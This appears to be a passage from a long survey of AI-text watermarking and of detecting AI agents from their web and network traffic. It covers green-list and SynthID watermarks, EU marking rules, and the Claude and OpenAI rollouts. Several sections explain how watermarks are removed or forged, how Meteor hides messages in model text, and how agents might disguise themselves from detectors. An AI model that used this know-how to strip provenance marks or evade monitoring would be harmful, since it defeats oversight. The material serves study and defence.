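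In autumn 2025, the detector Pangram flagged 42% of sampled student responses in Reagle's course. The next spring, Reagle checked every response, told students so, required links to version histories as additional evidence, and gave AI-written work a zero. The share flagged fell to 6%, but Reagle doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or hid it better. More students than ever dropped Reagle's courses in the first week that year, and the spring teaching evaluations were the worst since at least 2019. Reagle now plans to stop requiring well-written responses and rely more on in-class quizzes, which students have to answer without AI.

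## Text watermarks: proofs, performance tests and the first large deployments

Pangram and its rivals look for traces that a model happens to leave in its wording, whereas a provider that watermarks its model adds a trace on purpose and keeps the key for finding it. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, and a random number normally decides between them. If the provider uses a secret key to generate that number, the text can read just as well, and anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

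### The green-list watermark

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the provider's software takes four steps:

1. It combines the previous token with the secret key to compute a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses this number to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
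3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score that the model has given each green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random, as usual.

The lists change with every token, so the method doesn't favour the same words throughout the text. According to a summary on Experience League, Adobe's help site, the text also contains no invisible characters or metadata.

The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. If the green tokens together had a 50% chance, they now have 88%. But a red token that had a 99% chance still has at least 93%, so the bonus rarely displaces a token that was already very likely.

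To check a text, the detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the model. In text written without the key, about a share γ of the tokens will be green by chance. If a text of *n* tokens contains *g* green ones, the z-score gives the excess over chance in standard deviations:

z = (*g* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the text has 200 tokens. The expected number of green tokens is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.07 = 4.24. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would score that high. A provider that accepts a 1% false-positive rate could flag every text with at least 117 green tokens.

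The next table shows what happens when 65% of the tokens are green and the text gets longer.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of as many in unmarked text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 4% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

AI-text detectors can be biased against a particular writing style, but the green lists don't depend on style. A student with a small English vocabulary is no more likely than a novelist to pick green tokens. The calculation assumes that each token is a new draw, but a repeated phrase produces the same colours every time, so a detector should count it only once.

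Combining evidence from several essays is also safer with a watermark than with an ordinary detector. An ordinary detector may wrongly flag two essays because of the same feature of the writer's style, whereas the colours in one honest essay are almost independent of those in the next. A school could add up the counts from a whole term's essays, provided that the student did not quote the model or use it for permitted help.

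### How SynthID-Text differs

The bonus in the green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be under the model alone. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

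SynthID-Text chooses between such words with a tournament. If the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, the software draws two candidates with these probabilities. It then uses the key and the last few tokens to assign each word a 0 or a 1. The word with the higher number wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

Both candidates are "overcast" 36% of the time and "grey" 16% of the time. They differ the other 48% of the time, and over many contexts each word wins half of these contests. "Overcast" therefore comes out 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, as it would without the watermark.

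But the winners have more 1s than they would by chance. When the two candidates differ, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time, because that is how often at least one candidate has a 1. When they are the same, the winner has a 1 half the time. Overall, 62% of winners have a 1, compared with 50% of tokens in text written without the key. The real system plays many rounds for every token, with new numbers in each round, and the detector averages the results.

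If one word has a 99% chance, the candidates differ only 2% of the time and the share of 1s is 50.5%, which leaves almost nothing to detect. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one continuation is correct. Computer code and factual prose carry a weaker watermark for the same reason.

To test whether users noticed watermarks, DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and compared ratings across nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant, and raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

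The probabilities stay the same only on average over many keys or contexts. With one fixed key, the same preceding words always lead to the same assignment, so a model asked the same question many times may give less varied answers.

### Meteor: hiding messages from a censor

Three years before SynthID-Text appeared, censorship researchers had used the same idea to help evaders. *Meteor* (2021), by Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, hides a secret message in text that a language model writes, so that a censor who reads the text sees only ordinary model output. The method works as follows:

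1. The sender encrypts the message with a key that the recipient also has. To anyone else, the result looks like random bits.
2. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion.
3. The software reads the next encrypted bits as a binary fraction and writes the token whose part of the range contains it.
4. The recipient runs the same model on the same text, looks up that token's part of the range and recovers the bits that all numbers in it have in common.
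5. Both sides move past those bits, scramble the following ones again with the key and go on to the next token.

With three possible words, the division could look like this:

| Next word | Probability | Binary fractions that select it | Bits sent |
|---|---:|---|---|
| overcast | 1/2 | Those starting 0.0 | 0 |
| grey | 1/4 | Those starting 0.10 | 10 |
| windy | 1/4 | Those starting 0.11 | 11 |

To send the bits 10, a sender writes "grey". An unlikely word carries more bits than a likely one, and a word that is certain to come next carries neither bits nor a watermark.

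Meteor, which hides messages in a language model's text, and SynthID-Text, which watermarks it, both replace the random numbers used to choose words with numbers that depend on a key. In Meteor the evader holds the key and the censor can't find the pattern, while in watermarking the detector holds it and the pattern is hidden from a user who wants to pass off the text. A watermark only has to show whether a given model was involved, and this signal is spread over hundreds of tokens, so it can survive some edits. Meteor encodes as much of a message as possible, and one changed word can garble everything after it.

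Meteor can't hide that a model wrote the text. Like a tunnel through a real web connection, it is safe only if the censor is unwilling to block the ordinary traffic around it. In 2021 AI text was rare enough to look suspicious. Now that it is common on the web, a censor would do much more collateral damage by blocking it all.

### A watermark nobody can see without the key

Someone who collects enough output from a green-list model may notice that certain words follow others too often. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that a provider can prevent this. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The program may choose its own prompts and submit as many as it can process.

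Their method starts each answer with truly random choices. Once the opening contains enough of these to be practically unique, the software combines it with the key to generate the random numbers for the rest. Openings almost never recur, so the numbers don't either, and an outsider has no repeated pattern to study. The detector tries each possible opening until it finds one whose numbers fit the rest of the text. The proof depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that some keyed functions produce numbers no efficient program can tell from random ones.

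This undetectability makes the simplest version fragile, because editing the opening breaks the link between the key and the rest of the text. Later schemes tolerate changes to a fixed share of the tokens, but only if the model has a lot of choice at nearly every point in the text.

Sadasivan and colleagues' bound on detection still applies to anyone without the key, and an undetectable watermark makes AI text no easier for them to recognise. For a detector with the key, human and AI text may be statistically far apart even if the model writes exactly like a person.

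### Removal and forgery

An evader may be able to remove a watermark without being able to detect it. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues define a strong watermark as one that an attacker cannot erase without making the text noticeably worse. They prove that no such watermark can exist if the attacker can do two things. The first is to judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt. The second is to make random changes that preserve quality often enough and that, after many repetitions, can turn one good answer into practically any other.

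The attacker can then reach an almost random choice from all the good answers. Few of these answers can carry the watermark, or the detector would have a high false-positive rate, so the new text is almost certainly unmarked. The argument does not depend on how the watermark works, and the attacker needs no key. In experiments, the researchers removed three published watermarks with only a small loss of quality.

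The assumption about judging quality is doubtful for a long legal brief or a technical proof, where a small change can introduce an error few people would notice. But checking an answer is often easier than writing one, and attackers can use better judges as AI models improve. The other assumption fails if a question has only a few good answers. That doesn't help the provider much, because the model then has too little choice of words to embed a strong watermark.

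The proof shows that removal is possible, but it may take many steps, and ordinary editing often leaves part of the watermark behind because people who paraphrase tend to keep short runs of the original wording. In one set of tests, detecting a green-list watermark after thorough human paraphrasing took about 800 tokens of text on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

A forger tries to make text seem to come from a provider whose model did not write it. A watermark that survives small edits makes some forgery easier, because a forger can turn a harmless marked statement into a libel by changing a few words, and the watermark will remain. A forger can also try to learn the pattern from marked text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent less than $50 on queries and could both forge and remove leading watermarks with an average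 success rate above 80%. An undetectable watermark would prevent forgers from learning the pattern from the output alone, but not from unlimited queries to a detector.

### The European marking rules

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it. The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law. Since the law requires only what is feasible, a provider does not have to build the kind of watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible.

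A code of practice dated 10 June 2026 gives the details. Independent academic experts wrote it with more than 100 stakeholders from industry, academia and civil society. Providers can comply in other ways, but if the European Commission approves the code, those who follow it will be presumed to meet the law. Verfassungsblog considered approval likely. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, including several major AI providers.

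Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from the start. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

Ball objects that a machine-readable mark does not label content for readers, so someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from it. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) adds that a publisher can still print an article written entirely by AI without a label. Meanwhile, Claude marks text it has only proofread, even though the Act exempts such text.

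### Claude's watermark

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before the August deadline. Six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control word choice.

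The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Users see no label and can't turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The watermark identifies Claude but contains no information about the user or the conversation.

Anthropic takes a match to mean only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and may have written the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even if all the ideas are someone else's. A match therefore can't prove that a student broke a rule against AI-written work, especially if the school allows translation.

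Whether a match would expose someone who used Claude only for proofreading depends on how much Claude changed. Anthropic says a few corrected words may be too few to register, and a rough calculation with the green-list numbers supports this. In a 1,000-token essay where 65% of the tokens Claude chooses and half of the others are green, replacing 50 tokens would raise the z-score by only about 0.5 on average, while replacing 400 would raise it by about 3.8. Stan's objection is stronger where "proofreading" means a rewrite, as in the experiment by Karr and colleagues.

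Anthropic gives no detection rates in its explanation. It says only that longer passages give more confidence, that light editing probably leaves part of the watermark, and that a complete rewrite removes it.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were to mark eligible text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models, but OpenAI did not make it the global default.

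The table gives OpenAI's results at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The figures for unedited psychology passages are from Rijo. Those for the editing test, which started from a slightly lower rate, are from Dolejš's *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou* ("OpenAI is introducing watermarks for AI text, but they are far from bulletproof").

| Text | Watermark found |
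|---|---:|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, no changes | 92% |
| Same test, synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| Same test, synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

Detection falls faster than the share of unchanged words because changing a word also disturbs the checks on the words after it. Suppose each check depends on a token and the two before it. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, all three remain intact in only 0.75³, or 42%, of cases. A detector with normally distributed scores and an initial detection rate of 92% would then catch only about 23% of watermarked texts. If the editor changed a tenth of the tokens, the rate would be 65%. These estimates are close to OpenAI's results, which suggests that the steep drop is typical of such watermarks, although textGrain may use a different number of preceding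 tokens.

With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the same as the university's detector in the theory section, most matches would be wrong if marked text were rare. A stricter threshold would help but miss more marked text: by the same rough calculation, lowering the false-positive rate to one in 10,000 would reduce recall on 200-token passages from 80% to about 29%. Pangram has done better than this in tests on short essays in plain prose.

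A watermark has an advantage over a classifier such as Pangram when a model is new. Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but a provider can watermark a model from its first day, and the watermark detector doesn't have to learn how the model writes.

All these textGrain results come from OpenAI, which warns that good results in ideal conditions do not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. The company says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics and other text that can be worded in only a few ways. A watermark match also can't show how much a person contributed or whether the text is accurate (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*).

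The extent of the rollout is less clear. On 6 November, a month after the announcement, an explainer on Timewell (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

### Who may use the detectors

OpenAI initially lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". A teacher who pastes in an essay and finds no watermark may wrongly conclude that a person wrote it, and a false match could lead to an accusation. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a tool, later extended to audio, that lets anyone check whether an image came from OpenAI. OpenAI treats text differently because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it.

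Limiting access to the detector also protects the watermark from the trial and error that Srinivasan warned about, and makes it harder for a forger to find wordings that produce a match. The Great Firewall can't prevent this kind of testing, because it works by blocking connections and outsiders can see which ones fail. A watermark detector doesn't block anything, so its owner can decide who sees the results. If a school acts on those results, its students will learn something about what the detector finds, but much more slowly than they would from a public website.

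OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source. This need not weaken the watermark if the key stays secret and the method was designed to withstand public study. The Great Firewall depends much more on keeping its method secret, because anyone who knows its exemptions can use them.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. A school can apply, but a student it accuses has no equivalent right to run the check. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) complained more generally in November that most people can't test for the watermark in Claude's text. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal Anthropic credits as the origin of its type of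 watermark, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detector.

### Models without a watermark

Each provider's detector finds only its own watermark, so someone who doesn't know which model to suspect has to run every detector, and each extra test adds false alarms. With ten independent detectors that each have a false-positive rate of 1%, about 10% of unmarked texts would match at least one. Providers would have to use stricter thresholds, which would miss more short texts.

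The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote a text. The text may have come from an older model or one whose operator doesn't mark its output, or someone may have edited the watermark away. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that even when nobody is trying to defeat them, watermarks may cover text that a person mostly wrote and miss AI text that someone has heavily rewritten or translated.

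A watermark is harder for evaders to get rid of than Tor's outdated cipher list was, because Tor's developers could change their own software, while ChatGPT's users can't change how OpenAI's model picks words. They can switch to another model, though. If enough of them do, watermarks will mainly identify people who have nothing to hide or don't know about the watermark. Nobody has measured how many users have switched since August.

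Open models are the hardest case, because their users can switch the watermark off. Researchers have tried changing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the watermark appears in whatever the model writes. In tests on two small models, an attacker who altered the parameters enough to cut the detection rate to 50% also ruined the text. Even if this method works on larger models, it can't mark the output of copies that people have already downloaded.

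## Controlled experiments on recognising AI agents from their web traffic

A website operator trying to recognise a web agent has much more evidence than a teacher checking a finished essay for AI writing, because the operator can record everything the visitor's software sends.

### What a website can observe

| Layer | What the site can record | Example of a clue |
|---|---|---|
| TLS handshake | The ciphers and other options that the visitor's software offers, and their order | A crawler offers a different list from a browser |
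| HTTP headers | Lines in each request that describe the browser, its language and the purpose of the request | One line names Edge and another names Chrome |
| Browser attributes | Screen size, fonts, time zone, processor cores and similar settings | The browser reports no installed fonts |
| Timing | The gaps between requests | Bursts of requests alternate with long pauses |
| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | The pointer jumps straight to a button |

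The site receives the handshake before it sends a page, and headers come with every request, but it needs a script running in the visitor's browser to record attributes and behaviour.

Two experiments in 2026 tested these layers on purpose-built websites. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 sessions, split among booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions. Every visitor got a page with its own random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each session. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

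Kang, Jeong and colleagues built a similar system called MARK in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). They ran AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three ordinary crawlers, which download pages automatically. Some test pages were deliberately awkward, such as one where a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel.

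Both classifiers had to name the right agent as well as separate agents from people. The studies report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculate it for each class and take the average. A score of 1 means no errors.

| Evidence used | F1 in FP-Agent | F1 in MARK |
|---|---:|---:|
| TLS handshake | – | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | – | 0.79 |
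| Browser attributes | 0.82 | – |
| Timing | – | 0.85 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All layers in the study | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Why a real browser hides the agent

Most of these agents use Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, so their browser attributes mainly describe the computer they run on. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical attributes. Atlas ran only on the Mac, so the classifier learned to label those attributes "Atlas" and mislabelled the other two.

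MARK had the same difficulty with handshakes and headers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so similar in both that the classifier identified no Gemini sessions correctly from either layer alone. The handshakes differed most clearly in whether the browser preferred the cipher AES or ChaCha20. Even this probably reflected the machine, because Chromium chooses which to list first based on whether the hardware can speed up AES. By contrast, the three crawlers don't run a browser, and the classifier recognised each of them from the handshake, headers or timing alone with an F1 of at least 0.98.

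Agents that altered or assembled part of their browser's identity stood out. Skyvern reported the same screen size and New York time zone on a Mac and on a Linux machine. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, two headers disagreed about which browser was running. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers that state a request's purpose appeared in combinations that a real browser would not produce. The Skype imitations in "The Parrot is Dead" failed in a similar way. Houmansadr, who co-wrote that paper, also worked on MARK.

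These results mostly fit the second prediction, that fingerprints will catch imitators but not those who run the genuine software. One complication is that nearly all requests from AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in the MARK test had a header naming "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. Hardly anyone browses that way, so this header separates agents from people even though the browser is genuine. But the header reflects how the developer chose to run the browser, and Skyvern's requests did not include it.

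Neither experiment can settle the prediction, because people and agents used different computers. In FP-Agent, no student shared a browser fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that this could happen in practice. In MARK, all 30 people used the same laptop, supplied by the researchers, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could identify the source of the traffic, the F1 score for recognising people from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84. In a fairer test, people and agents would take turns on the same machines. Claude for Chrome runs as an extension in the user's own browser, so a site should see almost the same handshake and browser attributes whether Claude or the user is in control.

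A widely used commercial filter also missed most of the agents. Wang and colleagues put their site behind Cloudflare, a company that filters visitors for many websites, and turned on both AI-bot controls in its free plan. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven, but they had trained it on the same agents doing the same tasks. Cloudflare's paid services might have done better than its free plan.

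### How behaviour gives agents away

A person has to move the pointer to a button before clicking it, but automation software can send the click directly. With all seven agents tested in FP-Agent, the pointer jumped to each target instead of moving continuously across the page, while the students' pointers followed curved paths.

The agents also entered text differently from the students. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages, while Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys with average gaps of only 1.4, 5.3 and 9.5 milliseconds. The students left much longer and more variable gaps, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. ChatGPT Agent sometimes used the Windows shortcut for pasting while its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

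Scrolling gave clues to how an agent reads a page. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the element they needed, which suggests they were reading the page's code. Other agents scrolled down in short bursts, as if looking at one screenful at a time.

Like meek, these agents run genuine software but use it in an unusual way.

However, behaviour also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score using behaviour alone fell to 0.63–0.80. Adding browser attributes raised it to 0.93–0.97, but these came from the same computers as in training, so the improvement may not carry over to other computers.

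MARK's perfect score may also be partly due to its test pages. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. That clue might not exist on another site.

An agent's behaviour can also change with its instructions. Claude normally filled in text fields without pressing any keys. When the researchers told every agent to type its reply in the forum task, only Claude switched to keystrokes, which came less than a millisecond apart. No human types that fast, but a classifier trained only on Claude's usual method might not have recognised Claude.

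A site also has to wait for behavioural evidence. After three requests, MARK's F1 was just above 60%, and most of that came from the handshake and headers. In FP-Agent, the score for behaviour alone stopped improving after about three minutes. Adding browser attributes cut that to about one minute. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, so a site that relied on behaviour alone might reach its best accuracy only as the agent was leaving.

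### What a perfect score can prove

FP-Agent's test set contained about 109 human sessions, and with all its data the classifier mistook none of them for an agent. This does not mean that its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent human sessions all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

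For 109 sessions the limit is 2.7%, but the sessions were not independent because each student contributed about ten. A student with an unusual mouse or a habit of pasting text might set off the classifier every time. If each student's sessions always passed or failed together, the test would contain at most 56 independent results, and the limit would rise to at least 5.2%.

The next table shows what these limits would mean on a site where one visitor in 100 is an agent and the detector catches every agent.

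| Independent human results without a false alarm | Highest compatible false-positive rate | Lowest compatible precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 (MARK) | 9.5% | 10% |
| 56 (FP-Agent, by student) | 5.2% | 16% |
| 109 (FP-Agent, by session) | 2.7% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 91% |

The true rates may be far lower than these limits, since people and agents behaved very differently. But even after a perfect result on 109 sessions, nearly three-quarters of the visitors flagged on such a site could be people.

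The way the researchers divided the data could also make the classifier look better than it is. With about ten sessions per student, a random division would put sessions from almost every student in both the training and the test data. The test would then measure how well the classifier recognises students whose sessions it was trained on, which is easier than recognising new ones. Keeping each student's sessions together would prevent this, but the researchers don't mention doing so.

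All the students were undergraduates at one university. People who use screen readers, password managers or voice control may paste text or move the pointer much as an agent does. Neither study tested these people separately, although a site that blocked them could shut out people with disabilities.

### Agents that try to hide

Wang and colleagues say that the agents they studied "do not actively evade detection out of the box". Their results therefore apply to agents whose developers have not tried to make them look human. The researchers expect detection to become harder if developers try to do so.

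Kang and colleagues discuss evasion but leave experiments on it to future work. They argue that human behaviour is difficult to reproduce and that changing the TLS handshake would be harder still. The difficulty of changing the handshake matters little for an agent that runs a real browser, because its handshake is already genuine.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating Chrome. They then disguised the pointer's movement in increasingly elaborate ways, up to replaying recordings of real people. Their classifiers detected every agent at every level of disguise. The clues came from how the automation software carried out actions, not from how the model reasoned, so changing the pointer's path did not remove them.

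This is encouraging for detectors, but the human data came from another project, in which people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. The agents did different tasks on different sites, so the classifiers may have learned partly to tell puzzles from forms, rather than only people from agents. Each run had only about 154 human test sessions, too few to show that the false-positive rate is below 1.9%. All the disguises relied on the same automation software, so the result may not apply to agents that work another way.

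Choudhary and colleagues also tested detectors trained on only two categories, people and ordinary bots. Three of these misclassified between 30% and 39% of the agents as people. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a category for agents, and adding one eliminated the errors. But a fourth two-category detector caught every agent, so two categories can be enough. A simpler explanation for the other three detectors' errors is that their training data included no agents.

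Even an honest agent may have reason to hide that it is an agent, because hostile sites can use the same fingerprints to show agents different pages from those people see. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) demonstrated this on a small scale.

### Observers between the user and the AI

An internet provider or government can also look for AI use in the traffic between a user and an AI company. Like a border firewall, it sees only encrypted packets.

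Many AI services send each token as soon as the model has chosen it. Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes, so the size of a packet reveals the token's length. In the Microsoft study *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing could reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings repeated 100 times each, and also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. They then tested whether a classifier could recognise the money-laundering conversations.

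In a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, the projected precision for 17 models was 100% at 20% recall. This base rate is much more realistic than that of a balanced test, but the test was too small to support a claim of 100% precision.

The published numbers show why. At a recall of 50%, the projected precision for four of those models was only 10.5%. By the precision formula,

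0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000*f*) = 0.105

which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.043%, or one false alarm in about 2,340 innocent conversations. That is a fifth of the unrelated questions, and probably the whole innocent part of the test set. A single false alarm was therefore enough to lower the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%.

With no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, the observer would get about 13 false alarms for every target conversation on the network, and precision at 20% recall would be only 1.5%. If we treat the 17 models as one test, the lowest precision compatible with the results rises to about 21%. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading, but argue that such consistent results across models indicate a real risk.

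The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October, while some other providers declined or never answered. This partly fits the prediction that evaders will repair a published fingerprint, though here the providers were protecting their users from an observer. But the repair was incomplete. In a test on one model, random padding reduced the classifier's average precision across all levels of recall from 97.5% to 92.9%.

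Padding hides the lengths of tokens but not the longer pauses and bursts of an agent using tools. When an agent creates an image, for example, it may send some text, pause and then send a large file. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to identify custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular jobs. Its system, AgentPrint, divides a conversation into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction. A neural network then compares these counts with those of known agents.

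AgentPrint distinguished 50 popular GPTs with an F1 of 0.87. The score fell to 0.85 when the researchers added conversations with 166 other GPTs, which the system had to recognise as unfamiliar, but these made up only 428 of 7,739 recordings (5.5%). By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the 50 GPTs had about 48 million of roughly 172 million conversations in 2024, so more than two-thirds of real conversations would be with unfamiliar GPTs, and false alarms would be much more common than in the test. The researchers also assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online.

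An observer could also combine evidence from many conversations. Someone who often uses a medical agent, for instance, may be a doctor. Zhang and colleagues divided occupations into 12 groups and asked 49 people which agents they used. For 69% of them, the correct group was among the system's top three guesses, compared with 25% for random guessing. The guesses improved as the system was given more of the agents each person used, which fits the prediction that accumulated evidence is more reliable than a single verdict. But the researchers did not record these people's traffic, so they have not shown that an observer could get the same information from a real connection.

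## AI agents on live networks: declared identity, blocking and closed networks

Researchers who test fingerprints know which visitors are agents because they send the agents themselves, but the operator of a live website doesn't, so every count of AI traffic covers only the visitors that somebody recognised as AI. Most counts for 2026 also come from companies that sell bot filters or traffic analysis, which benefit when automated traffic looks like a large problem.

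### How much traffic comes from AI

*Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) compares figures from two filtering companies, DataDome and Cloudflare. *The Agentic Web Index*, by Known Agents, covers more than 5,000 sites that use the company's analytics. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports the data company 51Degrees' analysis of more than 3 billion visits.

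| Vendor | What it counted | All bots | AI bots |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages, one week to 5 June 2026 | 57.4% | – |
| DataDome | All requests to its customers, July 2025 to June 2026 | 26.5% | 1.25% |
| 51Degrees | Visits, year to May 2026 | – | 13% |
| Known Agents | Visits to its customers, undated | 35% | about 10% |

The shares of traffic that vendors attribute to AI bots differ tenfold, partly because the vendors count different things. When a person opens a page, their browser also requests its images and scripts. Many crawlers never fetch these, so bots look rarer in a count of all requests than in a count of pages. DataDome also misses some bots because about 60% of its customers use a delivery network that removes them before the traffic reaches DataDome.

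Nearly all of this AI traffic comes from crawlers that collect pages for training or search. DataDome recorded almost 25 billion AI requests from July to September 2026, and two Meta crawlers sent half of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Web agents, which DataDome calls agentic browsers, sent 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of an average month's AI traffic.

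These figures give a rough base rate for web agents. If 52.7 billion AI requests made up 1.25% of DataDome's traffic in the year to June, its customers received about 350 billion requests a month. On that estimate, recognised web agents sent about one request in 6,000. If their share of visits is similar, a detector that catches every agent and wrongly flags 0.1% of other visits would raise about six false alarms for each correct one. The true base rate is higher if many agents pass as people. It is also rising fast, since DataDome counted only 12.5 million agent requests in August.

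The mix of agents also changes quickly, so a classifier trained on July's agents would have been out of date by autumn. Traffic from Perplexity's Comet fell by 65% between July and September, while Meta's new agent, Muse, produced a third of September's total within days of its full release.

### Robots.txt, declared names and blocking

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary. Known Agents reports that bots follow the file 98.5% of the time, but Kang and colleagues cite several academic studies that found widespread violations by AI bots.

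Both findings can be true. The vendor's figure covers all bots, and the largest group is search engine crawlers, which have long followed the file. Bots that pose as people also can't lower the figure, because nobody counts them as bots. The academic studies are therefore better evidence of how AI bots behave.

Large AI companies give each of their crawlers its own name, which makes it easier for sites to choose which ones to admit. Pogorelec writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each use separate bots to collect training data, to index pages for AI search and to fetch pages when a user asks a question. A publisher can block the training bot and admit the other two. But blocking bots by name doesn't affect an agent that uses an ordinary browser and never gives a bot's name.

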